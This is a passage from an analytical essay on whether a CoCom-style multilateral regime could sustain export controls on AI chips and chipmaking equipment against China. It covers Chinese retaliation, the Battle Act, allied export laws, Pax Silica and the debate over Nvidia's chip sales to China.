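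China has also let some American measures pass without carrying out its threats. It warned of countermeasures against the new restrictions on renting advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to a bank analyst quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). The restrictions took effect on 19 November, and five days later China extended the suspension of its minerals ban. It may have decided that the truce mattered more than retaliating, or it may be waiting until January to respond.

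### How strong China's position is

People who favour tighter controls respond to the argument about Chinese trade by saying that China also depends on the West, that its dominance in minerals will weaken, and that controls on a few chokepoints affect little trade.

China does depend on the West, because its chipmakers need foreign machines and its exporters need foreign customers. When China announced its October 2025 rules, Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on sales of critical software. China suspended the rules within about a month. The United States could not make a comparable threat to the Soviet Union because the two countries traded little with each other.

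An export control gives a government leverage over China because the government might lift it, but once lifted, the control no longer keeps technology from China. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for a year of easier access to rare earths, and during that year the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies could buy more freely. Mutual dependence may therefore restrain China and the West from extreme measures without making export controls easier to sustain.

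China's hold on minerals will probably weaken, but slowly. Each suspension of its export controls gives foreign companies time to build stockpiles and find other suppliers, just as the Dutch delay in 2023 and 2024 gave Chinese chipmakers time to buy DUV machines. But China has more control over the pace than the Netherlands had, because it still licenses many of the exports and can limit how much each buyer receives.

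New mines alone would not end dependence on China, because a country that digs up its own rare earths may still have to send them there for refining and then buy back the magnets. Freedom Bunker puts China's share of magnet production at 94 per cent and predicts that China will dominate the supply chain until at least 2030. Trump said in November that the United States would "catch them" within ten months, which looks very unlikely given those figures. Gallium production is also hard to expand, because producers obtain the metal mostly as a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and a company will seldom build a refinery just for the gallium.

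China's rare earth and magnet industries should be easier to copy than advanced chipmaking. Companies outside China already refine some rare earths and make some magnets, though they struggle to match Chinese prices. Only ASML makes EUV machines. If both sides spent heavily on substitutes, the West could probably replace Chinese minerals sooner than China could replace EUV lithography. Washington and some of its partners have begun to fund mineral projects through Pax Silica, but an export control adopted in the next year or two would take effect well before most new plants could open.

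Narrow controls affect little trade, so their direct cost is small. ASML's total sales to China in 2025 equalled less than 1 per cent of the Netherlands' annual output, and the company could replace some of them with sales elsewhere.

But the short list that Marks and Bhandari propose would not necessarily limit the retaliation. China can answer a control on one type of machine by withholding a material or part that a much larger industry needs, as the Nexperia dispute showed. The damage then depends on how easily buyers can replace the Chinese product, regardless of the value of the machines withheld. Narrow controls may still make retaliation less likely, because China has less reason to accept the harm of a wider conflict over a few machines. The two months of suspensions in force now are consistent with that, but too short to prove it.

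Acting together could also make it harder for China to single out one country. In November 2025 the European Union added several Dutch controls to its common list, so every member state now requires a licence to export immersion DUV machines from the Union. ASML says this changed nothing for the company, which already needed a Dutch licence. But because the requirement is now European law, China can less easily treat it as a Dutch decision.

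Adopting an export control jointly does not by itself spread the harm from Chinese retaliation among the members. If China withholds chips from Dutch or German carmakers, the carmakers need replacements within weeks, and easier trade within a new CoCom would help only if another member could supply those chips. Governments that want a joint control to survive retaliation would have to agree in advance on who will release stocks, who will increase production and who will pay.

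## Whether the United States can still bring its allies along

In CoCom's early years, the United States could afford to cover much of what the embargo cost its allies. Its aid helped Western Europe buy elsewhere what it had once bought from the East. Today the United States offers allies lower tariffs and exemptions from its own export rules, and it asks for their help against China, which some of them fear much more than others do.

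### American aid and the Battle Act

Between the end of the Second World War and late 1952, the United States gave Western Europe about $25.8 billion in net grants and credits. Britain received $6.4 billion in economic aid, France $4.5 billion and Italy $2.4 billion, much of it through the Marshall Plan. President Truman reported these figures in a letter to Congress of 30 December 1952 (Truman Library, 1952). By then most new aid was military. A U.S. Senate report on the Mutual Security Act of 1951 describes a ceiling of about $7.5 billion for friendly countries, of which $6 billion was for military equipment.

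The aid gave allied governments something to lose if they broke the embargo, and it also made the embargo affordable. Britain, for example, bought grain and timber from the Soviet bloc. Replacing them would have taken dollars it did not have, so it would have had to spend less on defence or accept a lower standard of living. Truman wrote that American aid had helped Western Europe reduce its dependence on such imports, and he expected more strategic goods to flow east if the aid stopped.

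Congress nevertheless decided to use the aid as a threat. The House of Representatives approved the Battle Act unanimously and the Senate by 55 votes to 16, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, and Truman signed it on 26 October 1951. The text that the U.S. Congress (1951) adopted worked as follows:

1. An American administrator had 30 days to list the goods that aid recipients should withhold from the Soviet bloc.
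2. Sixty days after that, any recipient that knowingly let a listed item go there would lose all its military, economic and financial aid.
3. For arms, ammunition and atomic materials, the president could make no exceptions. For other listed goods, such as petroleum and machines for making weapons, he could continue the aid if ending it would "clearly be detrimental" to American security. He had to explain each exception to six congressional committees and review it every quarter.

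The embargo lists took effect on 24 January 1952, and Truman made an exception in every case that arose that year. The Netherlands had let oil drilling equipment go to Poland, Italy had let a grinding machine go to Romania, and Denmark had let a tanker go to the Soviet Union. These shipments were worth $3.3 million in total. In December he excused Britain, France and Italy for another $2.5 million of goods, including metalworking machines, compressors and ball bearings.

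All of these goods were owed under commitments made before the lists existed. Some governments had promised in trade agreements to allow the exports, and in many cases the Soviet bloc had already delivered timber, grain or coal in exchange. Truman told Congress that ending aid over $2.5 million worth of goods that had already shipped would put a $25 billion investment in Western defence at risk.

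No later president appears to have cut off a CoCom member's aid under the act either. Washington did withhold aid from Ceylon for several years because it sold rubber to China, but Ceylon was not a member. According to the U.S. Code, other legislation superseded the Battle Act in October 1979.

The threat to cut off aid may have had some effect. When Washington asked West European governments to freeze the remaining deliveries, they reviewed the deliveries and cancelled about a quarter. No aid recipient was known to have shipped arms or atomic materials, the goods for which a cut-off was mandatory, though NATO governments had little wish to arm the Soviet Union anyway. But the United States could not easily punish countries whose armies it needed. It would face the same difficulty today if it cut ASML off from American components, because TSMC would then get fewer lithography machines and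 Nvidia fewer chips.

### Tariffs in place of aid

Washington no longer finances its wealthy allies, but it can tax their exports to the United States and lower the tax for governments that cooperate. Its dealings with Taiwan are an example. In January 2026, the two sides agreed that Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026). The trade agreement that followed in February set the general American tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 per cent and exempted 2,072 categories of product, according to BowerGroupAsia's *US, Taiwan Sign Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

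In this deal, money flows from Taiwan to the United States, the reverse of Marshall aid. The comparison isn't exact, because the Taiwanese companies will own what they build and expect to profit from it. Still, European governments in 1949 received help they could get nowhere else, whereas Taiwan's government got a smaller tariff increase than it might otherwise have faced.

Washington can raise or lower a tariff by a few points, which gives it one advantage over the Battle Act. The act forced the president to choose between ending all of a country's aid and ending none of it, which made him reluctant to act over a few machines. But the same flexibility makes a lower tariff an unreliable reward, because a government could change its export laws to get one and then see Washington raise the tariff again over an unrelated dispute.

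Lower tariffs also do little for the companies that lose Chinese customers. A general tariff cut for Dutch exporters wouldn't replace ASML's sales in China. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset these uneven costs if it wants allied controls to last. He points to Japan, where the 2023 decision to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment was controversial because some officials and business leaders feared Beijing's reaction and the loss of Chinese customers. He adds that disputes in Washington over Nvidia's sales to China make allies doubt American resolve.

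Little money is available to offset such losses. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even if the whole fund went to toolmakers, which is not its purpose, it would replace only a small part of what ASML alone sells in China.

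### Which allies fear China

CoCom's European members were embargoing the same country whose army they feared, and American troops were stationed in West Germany to help stop it. The embargo and the American security guarantee therefore served the same purpose. The main chip-supplying states today are in very different positions:

- Taiwan faces the most direct threat, because China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. It relies on American weapons but has no treaty that obliges the United States to defend it.
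- Japan lies close to China, disputes islands with it and hosts tens of thousands of American troops.
- South Korea also hosts American troops, but mainly to deter North Korea. After it accepted an American missile-defence system in 2016, China punished South Korean companies and tourism.
- The Netherlands and Germany are far from China and worry mainly about Russia.

Fear of China can also make a government less willing to join export controls. Taiwan's fear of invasion gives it a strong reason to keep chip technology from China, but a government that fears economic retaliation has a reason to stay out. China's ambassador to the Netherlands tried to encourage fear of retaliation when he warned, as CSIS quotes him, that "China won't just swallow this".

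An ally can adopt controls without being in military danger itself. The Netherlands has little to fear from the Chinese navy, yet it has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019. The United States urged it to, and Dutch governments have their own concerns about Chinese military use of the technology. Distance from China seems to affect how much more trade an ally will give up, particularly in older machines that sell in larger numbers.

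European governments could come to see China as part of the Russian threat. In 2024 NATO's leaders called China a "decisive enabler" of Russia's war against Ukraine, partly because it supplied Russia with dual-use goods. China's support for Russia gives Europe a security reason to restrict exports to China, regardless of what happens around Taiwan. But Europeans will follow Washington for this reason only if they believe that Washington also regards Russia as an adversary.

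Recent American policy has weakened that belief. In February 2025 the United States voted with Russia against a European-backed United Nations resolution on the war, and the following month briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Beijing announced a meeting of the Chinese, Russian and American leaders in Shenzhen. Truman could tell Congress that British and French soldiers and American aid served a common defence, but a Dutch minister defending lost sales to China would find it harder to make that case now.

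The Dutch government has been looking to its European neighbours for security. On 2 December 2026, Prime Minister Rob Jetten and President Macron signed a framework for defence cooperation focused on deterrence. Jetten stressed cooperation on nuclear deterrence, including at sea, and warned that Russia threatened the whole continent, according to News' *France, Netherlands sign defense agreement on deterrence* (2026). He also cited ASML's cooperation with Mistral, a French AI company, as an example of European industrial ties. A French shipbuilder is already making four submarines for the Dutch navy, and the Netherlands is involved in French and British plans for a possible force in Ukraine, according to Naval Today's *Netherlands and France seek closer submarine cooperation* (2026).

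The Netherlands is still in NATO, and France cannot soon replace American forces in Europe. But Washington can ask less of the Dutch as they come to rely less on American protection. For now, Europe's divisions help Washington. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive chip policy reduces its bargaining power, despite ASML's position.

The Dutch government is also keeping up its relations with Beijing. On 25 November the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers reaffirmed the importance of consultations on export controls and of existing channels on semiconductor technology, among other fields (Government of the Netherlands, *Declaration of Common Understanding between the Netherlands and China*, 2026). These talks may only let Dutch officials explain their rules. CoCom's members also negotiated trade agreements with the Soviet bloc while embargoing it,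 but they discussed their controls in secret and with one another.

### What allied laws allow

CSIS surveyed allied export laws in early 2025 and found them a smaller obstacle than allied governments had suggested before 2022. Most allies had the legal power to control additional goods, but they generally could not aim controls at China as a whole or at particular Chinese companies.

| Power | United States | Netherlands and Germany | Japan and South Korea | Taiwan |
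|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control goods outside the Wassenaar lists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apply chip controls to all of China | Yes | No | No | In part |
| Restrict exports to named companies | Yes, through the Entity List | Only through sanctions law | Yes, but for narrower purposes | Yes, but for narrower purposes |
| Stop citizens from helping Chinese chip factories | Yes | No, except where weapons of mass destruction are involved | Same limit in export law, though South Korea also uses a law on industrial secrets | Yes, through laws other than export controls |

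European Union law gives member states the power in the first row. Article 9 of the Union's 2021 export regulation lets a government control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Dutch government used it for its 2023 rule on chipmaking equipment. Japan relied on a 1949 foreign trade law. Both laws were already in force when the 2022 proposal called on allies to acquire such powers. The proposal was right that most allies could not name a target, but the Netherlands and Japan did not need new legislation to start controlling the machines that mattered most.

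A government that cannot name China in its export rules can still restrict sales there by requiring a licence for many destinations, then approving sales to Taiwan and refusing those to China. This is manageable for a machine that costs tens of millions of euros and has few buyers. It works less well for parts and materials with thousands of customers, because officials would have to examine many harmless sales to find the few they want to stop. A licence requirement also does not guarantee refusal. At the time of the survey, American officials generally presumed they would refuse chip exports to China, but Japan's government reportedly made no such presumption for equipment.

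Kevin Wolf, one of the two proposers of the 2022 design, told the US Senate in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese citizens could go on helping advanced chip factories in China under the agreement with their governments. He said neither government would have an equivalent of the Entity List. He also said neither would specifically control goods for making chipmaking equipment in China, so their companies could sell Chinese toolmakers things that American companies could not.

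Allied companies can also move production out of their government's reach. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export to South Korea three chemicals that chipmakers use. According to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites, Japanese companies responded by producing the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea. This was legal because Japan had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. A Dutch or Japanese company could in principle do the same with equipment for China, although production of a lithography machine would be far harder to move than production of a chemical.

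Political hesitation and slow procedure considerably weakened export controls even where governments had the power to act. The Netherlands and Japan announced plans to restrict chipmaking equipment in March 2023, but the Japanese rule didn't take effect until July and the Dutch one until September. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July of that year, compared with $2.9 billion in the same two months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan, according to a Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS. Some of the increase might have happened anyway, because Chinese firms were building new factories.

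Allied controls have since become somewhat stronger. Like-minded governments have begun to coordinate controls on items outside the international lists, an approach officials call "Wassenaar minus one" because it leaves out Russia. The European Union added several Dutch controls to its common list in 2025, so a company can no longer avoid them by exporting from another member state. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted organisations, and Taiwanese companies now need a licence to supply them. European governments still have no comparable way to name a Chinese chipmaker in their export law.

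### Exemptions and the Taiwan agreement

In December 2024, BIS exempted Dutch and Japanese equipment from its export rule. Such an exemption is one of the main benefits that the 2022 design offered members of a new regime. South Korea did not receive one, so the rule covered its chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory even when South Korean companies exported them from South Korea. CSIS notes that the country might earn an exemption by adopting equivalent controls.

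The prospect of an exemption gives allied governments a reason to match American controls, but it weakens the case for joining a committee. The Netherlands and Japan already have the exemption, though neither has accepted a charter or a common list. Washington can also withdraw it, and the MATCH Act would require that if their controls fell behind American ones.

Taiwan has gone further. Just Security interprets Article 5.2 of Taiwan's trade agreement with the United States as requiring Taiwan to write the foreign direct product rule into its own regulations. Thomson Reuters likewise says Taiwan committed to aligning its export controls. The Global Taiwan Institute (2026) notes that the agreement builds on Taiwan's existing export controls and investment screening.

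Suppose a Taiwanese company wants to send a Chinese factory a tool made with American technology. BIS can already demand a licence and punish the company if it sells without one, but American officials cannot search its offices in Taiwan. If the sale also breaks Taiwanese law, Taiwanese customs officers can stop the shipment and prosecutors can question the staff. Taiwan's enforcement could therefore matter more than the extra legal prohibition.

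The clause was not yet in force when the two sides signed the agreement. Taiwan's cabinet still had to submit it to the legislature, according to BowerGroupAsia. Taiwan would also have less say than CoCom's smaller members, which could block additions to the common list. It would be agreeing to follow rules that BIS writes and can change.

Other allies are unlikely to accept the same terms. Taiwan needs American support against China, the country the controls target, and its companies sell a large share of their chips to American customers. The European Union made a much looser promise in its August 2025 joint trade statement with the United States, saying that it planned to work with Washington on security requirements to stop AI technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". South Korea and Japan would face more pressure than Europe to accept a clause like Taiwan's, but they have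 more to lose in China.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to strengthen the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, counted 25 signatories by August 2026. Thirty-five countries signed a separate document, the AI Opportunity Statement, but signing it does not make a country a member of Pax Silica.

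The Netherlands attended the first summit but did not sign, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, wrote in 2026 that the Dutch had stayed outside despite repeated American invitations, and that Taiwan was also taking part without signing. But by the summit of 25 June 2026, the Netherlands and Germany were members, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The European Commission signed for the European Union the same day (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

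On 15 November 2026 ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States and Britain, four Asian countries (India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea), three Middle Eastern ones (Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates), and Australia. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the full text, in which the signatories agree that protecting two things is "a shared endeavor":

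- Sensitive technologies. These include goods, software, materials and knowledge that hostile actors could use to gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the signatories.
- Critical infrastructure. This covers the ports, communications, energy systems and digital platforms on which AI supply chains depend.

The signatories also agreed to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, on policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in key industries, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. It had not announced who would sit on them or when they would first meet, according to VOA's *미한 등 10개국, ‘AI 공급망 보호’ 선언…5개 분야 실무그룹 추진*.

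Of the six countries that Just Security proposed for a new CoCom, the United States, Japan and South Korea signed the declaration, and the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan did not. Their absence may mean little, since the State Department called the meeting a "Founders Retreat" and may not have invited governments that joined in June. But without the Netherlands, the signatories cannot control the supply of lithography machines.

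The table compares the arrangements built so far with CoCom.

| | CoCom | American exemptions for allies | US–Taiwan agreement | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named target | Communist states, chosen jointly | American rules name China; Dutch and Japanese rules do not | China, through the American rules that Taiwan would adopt | None |
| Common list | Three, agreed unanimously | None, though national lists overlap | Taiwan would follow American controls | None, only a broad definition |
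| Joint licensing | Members issued licences but reviewed each other's exceptions | None | None | None |
| Veto | Every member had one | None; BIS decides who is exempt | Taiwan has none over American rules | None over other members' exports |
| Enforcement | Each member policed its own companies | Each ally does so, and BIS can withdraw its exemption | Taiwan would enforce the rules alongside BIS | Signatories promise to cooperate in enforcing their own policies |

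### A successor to CoCom or a supply-chain club

Some of the declaration's language would suit an export control regime. It defines sensitive technologies by the harm that hostile actors could do with them, much as CoCom based its embargo on military use. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* describes preventing the unauthorised transfer of sensitive knowledge as a central objective. The working group on security could turn the definition into a list, which members could then adopt under their own laws. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some people in India already see Pax Silica as a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

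The lack of a treaty or penalties does not rule this out, since CoCom had neither. Pax Silica also includes countries that a committee of toolmakers would leave out, such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Both are important for data centres and the chip trade, and Bhandari wanted countries like them in a new regime because of resale. A planned American system for checking cargo, starting in Panama, would compare shipping records with customs declarations. It could help officials find chips shipped under false descriptions, a problem CoCom never solved. The State Department has offered up to $50 million for the system, but as of mid-November Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had received the money.

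Alternatively, Pax Silica's members may want to build supply chains together and avoid the subject of denying technology to China. The Atlantic Council describes the initiative as an attempt to create an economic order, "not just denying China". Pax Silica chooses members for what they can contribute, such as Australia's minerals, Qatar's capital or Sweden's telecommunications equipment. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs the initiative, said in June that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He was talking about the AI Opportunity Statement, though he made the remark at a Pax Silica summit.

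The San Francisco text fits this reading better. It does not mention China, and Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the agreement imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The signatories promise to cooperate on enforcing their "respective policies", so each is free to have a weak policy. On the day they signed, BIS released its rule on remote access to chips in foreign data centres. Several signatories host such data centres, but Washington issued the rule as its own rather than jointly with them.

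Pax Silica's membership may also make stricter controls harder to adopt. Nearly all of CoCom's members were allied with the United States, and those with advanced industries were asked to withhold their own goods. Several Pax Silica members joined partly to obtain American technology. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework would have limited how many advanced chips India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates could buy, and the Atlantic Council reports that all three objected to how the framework ranked them. They have little reason to support a control list that might one day restrict them too.

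Avoiding the word "China" has not satisfied Beijing. Tseng reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, responded to the declaration by criticising "exclusive groupings". The omission may still matter to the members, because a government that has signed a general statement about supply chains can truthfully tell Beijing that it has accepted no new restrictions. The Dutch government joined Pax Silica in June and reaffirmed its export control talks with China in November. This would have been harder if it had joined a body that named China as its target.

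A supply-chain club could still make export controls easier to sustain. International Intrigue, a newsletter, suggests that Helberg sees no conflict between selling chips to China and building Pax Silica, because the initiative aims to break China's hold on the materials chipmakers need. If its members found other sources of gallium and rare earth magnets, China would have less to retaliate with. An ally that had refused to restrict exports of a machine because it feared losing its supply of magnets might then agree.

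CoCom's early history is some evidence that Pax Silica is not becoming its successor. CoCom's founders had a detailed embargo list by the month they agreed on the framework, while Pax Silica has existed for a year without a list, a target or a procedure for reviewing exports. A common list is more likely to come from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, perhaps joined by South Korea and Taiwan. The first three already control much of the same equipment, and the Dutch and Japanese would not need new laws to start. All five could agree on a list without waiting for the other members of Pax Silica.

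## What changes when the technology is commercial from the start

Most of the goods on any common list that governments agree on will be products that companies developed for ordinary customers. History partly supports some critics' view that this sets the present controls apart from CoCom's. They argue that CoCom guarded technology that armed forces had paid for, while AI chips grew out of video games and cloud computing. The American government did buy nearly all of the first integrated circuits, but by the late 1970s it bought only about an eighth of American semiconductors, and CoCom continued for more than 15 years after that.

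### Who bought the first chips and who buys them now

The table shows the share of American chip firms' shipments that went to the federal government. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) gives the figures for all semiconductors, and *History of Computer Communications* gives those for integrated circuits, which combine many transistors and their connections on one piece of semiconductor.

| Year | Government share of all semiconductors | Government share of integrated circuits |
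|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 38% | Not yet invented |
| 1960 | 48% | No figure |
| 1962 | 39% | 100% |
| 1964 | 28% | 85% |
| 1966 | 27% | 53% |
| 1968 | 25% | 37% |
| 1973 | 6% | No figure |
| 1977 | 12% | No figure |

The semiconductor figures include purchases by civilian agencies such as NASA, so the military share was somewhat lower.

Private customers were slow to buy integrated circuits. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major chip firm, chose not to use them in its new 360 series of computers. In 1962 NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force soon did the same for the Minuteman II missile. The Air Force cared more about reliability than price. *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership* (Kreps 2026) describes two equivalent computers that Texas Instruments built under Air Force sponsorship, one with 9,000 separate components and the other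 with 587 integrated circuits. The second had far fewer connections that could fail. These early orders let firms increase production and lower their prices until commercial customers became interested.

The government's share then fell because the commercial market grew much faster. Government semiconductor purchases doubled from $258 million in 1960 to $536 million in 1977, while total shipments grew more than eightfold.

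AI chips have had mainly commercial buyers from the beginning. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of it, and smaller AI cloud providers, industrial companies and other businesses for another $47.5 billion. Nvidia does not report military sales separately, and armed forces can also rent its chips from cloud companies, so the exact military share is unknown. Kreps concludes that the American government sponsored the early chip industry but is only a customer of today's leading AI companies.

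### Why the contrast is only partial

Sales figures understate how commercial early chips were. Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947 while looking for better switches for telephone exchanges, and Slomovic notes that there is no evidence that military demand played a significant part in this. Jack Kilby built the first integrated circuit at Texas Instruments in 1958. The Army was paying for the project he had been hired to work on, but he thought its approach was a dead end and developed his own without government money. Robert Noyce, whose company Fairchild made the circuit practical to manufacture, estimated in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that an initial $2 million from the government had led to about $100 million of research spending. Companies paid for much of that research themselves, partly because they expected the armed forces to buy the results.

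AI is less purely commercial than its current customer base suggests. Kreps points out that the federal government funded decades of basic research in the field before private companies took the lead.

CoCom also had to deal with commercial technology in its later years. By the 1970s many chip firms no longer wanted military orders, because the armed forces needed chips that could withstand unusual temperatures and radiation, wanted the same model for the whole life of a weapon, and ordered in unpredictable quantities. In 1979 the Defense Department started a programme to develop the fast chips it could not buy commercially. The programme's cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. CoCom's last 15 years are therefore a better guide to controlling AI chips than its early years.

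### The Bucy Report and the personal computer

In 1976 a Defense Department task force recommended controlling know-how more than products. Its chairman, J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments, came from the commercial chip industry, and its report is usually called the Bucy Report. A country that learns to make computers can supply its own army for years, rather than having only the one computer it bought.

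Congress adopted this approach in the Export Administration Act of 1979. The act required the Defense Department to focus on design and manufacturing know-how, "keystone" equipment for making and testing products, and goods sold with advanced instruction in their use. Current controls on lithography machines and the engineers who service them are based on much the same reasoning.

In principle, a government that controlled know-how could allow more exports of finished products. But Lind and Mastanduno recount that the Bucy Report also called for controls on computers in ordinary commercial use, because they would improve the "cultural preparedness" of the Soviet people to use advanced technology. By that reasoning, even a computer in a Soviet school could be a strategic good. The argument has no obvious limit, since almost any modern product teaches its users something.

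Personal computers soon tested this reasoning. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States urged CoCom's other members to restrict them more tightly, including models in common commercial use. The Defense Department still insisted on the controls in the 1980s, although, as the Economist put it, the machines "could be bought by anybody at a thousand different places." Such a rule gives honest exporters a lot of paperwork but hardly hinders a buyer who can send someone to a shop. In July 1989 the US commerce secretary, Robert Mosbacher, lifted American controls on a common class of office computer because Soviet-bloc buyers could get similar machines elsewhere. The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, objected.

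Controls on personal computers failed because firms in many countries made the machines and shops sold them to anyone. Advanced AI chips are just as commercial but less widely available, because only a few companies design them, fewer can manufacture them, and most go to large customers whom the sellers know by name. They would become as hard to control as personal computers were if Chinese or other manufacturers could supply comparable chips in large numbers.

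### What commercial origin does change

A government has less influence over a technology it neither owns nor pays for. When the Air Force was a chip firm's main customer, it could specify what it wanted and keep the details secret. BIS can only forbid Nvidia from selling certain products, and Nvidia can respond by designing a chip just below the limit, as it did with the H20. In 2025 the US government tried to regain some influence over chipmaking by taking a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, but it has no similar stake in most of the companies whose exports it controls.

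Military goods are also harder to tell from civilian ones. Under CoCom, an export official could sometimes judge a chip's purpose from its specifications, because a chip built to survive radiation in a missile differs from one in a pocket calculator. An AI chip sits in an air-conditioned data centre whoever uses it. The same processor could help a hospital read scans and an army study satellite images.

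Officials can respond by restricting every chip above a certain performance, but a fixed limit covers more ordinary products each year as chips improve. The Diplomat pointed this out about the October 2022 rules, which set such limits. Unless BIS raises the limits, they would eventually cover everyday equipment, as CoCom's computer controls did, but if it raises them too quickly, they will no longer restrict much.

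Companies also lobby over the rules, sometimes for tighter ones. In 2025 senators proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed the bill, while Microsoft and Amazon supported it because it would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*. The White House sided with Nvidia, and Congress left the measure out of that year's defence bill. The GAIN AI Act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said this December that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it, as Eastland reports.

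### Military-civil fusion

If officials cannot tell what a chip is for by examining it, they have to look at the buyer. China's policy of military-civil fusion makes buyers harder to judge, because a commercial AI company may work on military projects and a defence institute may pass its research to private firms.

CoCom's members faced a milder version of the problem. According to Lind and Mastanduno, little technology moved between the Soviet military and civilian sectors. Soviet planners could still divert an imported computer to a weapons plant, but Soviet civilian companies were not developing advanced technology that the army would want. China's internet companies are among the country's leading AI developers, so their work could help the Chinese army even if no chip leaves their data centres.

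According to The Diplomat, the October 2022 controls reflected Washington's assumption that it could no longer distinguish military from civilian users in China. This helps explain why BIS moved from restricting particular companies to restricting the whole country. The assumption may be too sweeping, because a policy of sharing with the military does not prove that every company takes part. But foreign officials have few ways to check, and Chinese companies must hand over information when the Communist Party demands it.

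Military-civil fusion can justify almost unlimited controls, as the Bucy Report's argument about computers could. Some members of Congress argue that anything that strengthens China's economy also strengthens its army. Representative Blaine Luetkemeyer, for example, has said, "We've got to stop everything going to China." Few allies would join an embargo on that basis, and the second Trump administration has loosened controls on chips. Its January 2026 rule lets American companies sell to Chinese civilian customers if they certify that no military user is involved. If the assumption behind the 2022 controls is right, those certificates provide little assurance that the chips won't reach the military.

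### The case for selling chips to China

The argument for selling AI chips to China is partly that China should remain dependent on American chips. Most AI developers write software for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, the company's programming tools, and they would have to rewrite and retest much of it to switch to another maker's chips. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers lose the income and feedback they need to improve if Chinese developers stay with Nvidia. The US government could also still cut off supplies later. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that shutting American chipmakers out of China could benefit their Chinese competitors. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, repeatedly suggested that selling more chips to China would strengthen American technological leadership. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler likewise said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement (2026)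 that controlled sales of Nvidia's H200 chip would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

The other part of the argument is that Nvidia has to fund its research from sales, whereas the Air Force could pay for better chips out of its own budget. Nvidia (2026) spent $7.1 billion on research and development in the quarter that ended in July 2026, about 7 per cent of its revenue. In August 2025 it estimated that year's Chinese market for its data-centre products at about $50 billion, according to VectorShift. If Nvidia had won that whole market and spent the same share of the revenue on research, it would have had another $3.7 billion that year to develop new chips.

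The research argument is currently weak, because Nvidia has plenty of money and too few chips. In the same quarter it returned about $26 billion to shareholders, more than three times what it spent on research. Gregory Allen of CSIS argues in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* that since 2022 there have always been more buyers than chips, so any chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for customers elsewhere. Nvidia disputed that there was a shortage when it opposed the GAIN AI Act. But in November 2026 Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said the company expected to do well despite new export controls, "with demand far exceeding supply" (NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*). The argument would become stronger if demand elsewhere fell, or if chips for China used factory capacity that nobody else wanted.

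The dependence argument has a different problem. The Chinese government wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips and can restrict imports. Sacks himself said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Washington's sudden policy changes have given Chinese buyers another reason to look for suppliers at home. While the dependence lasts, they can use American chips to train models, some of which may have military uses.

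Selling older chips to China would make most sense if the United States could supply enough to take business from Huawei but not enough to let China catch up in AI. Nobody knows whether such a quantity exists. For now the case against selling looks stronger, because China gets the extra computing power at once, while the benefits to the United States depend on Beijing tolerating a dependence on American chips that it is trying to end.

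### From the H20 to the H200

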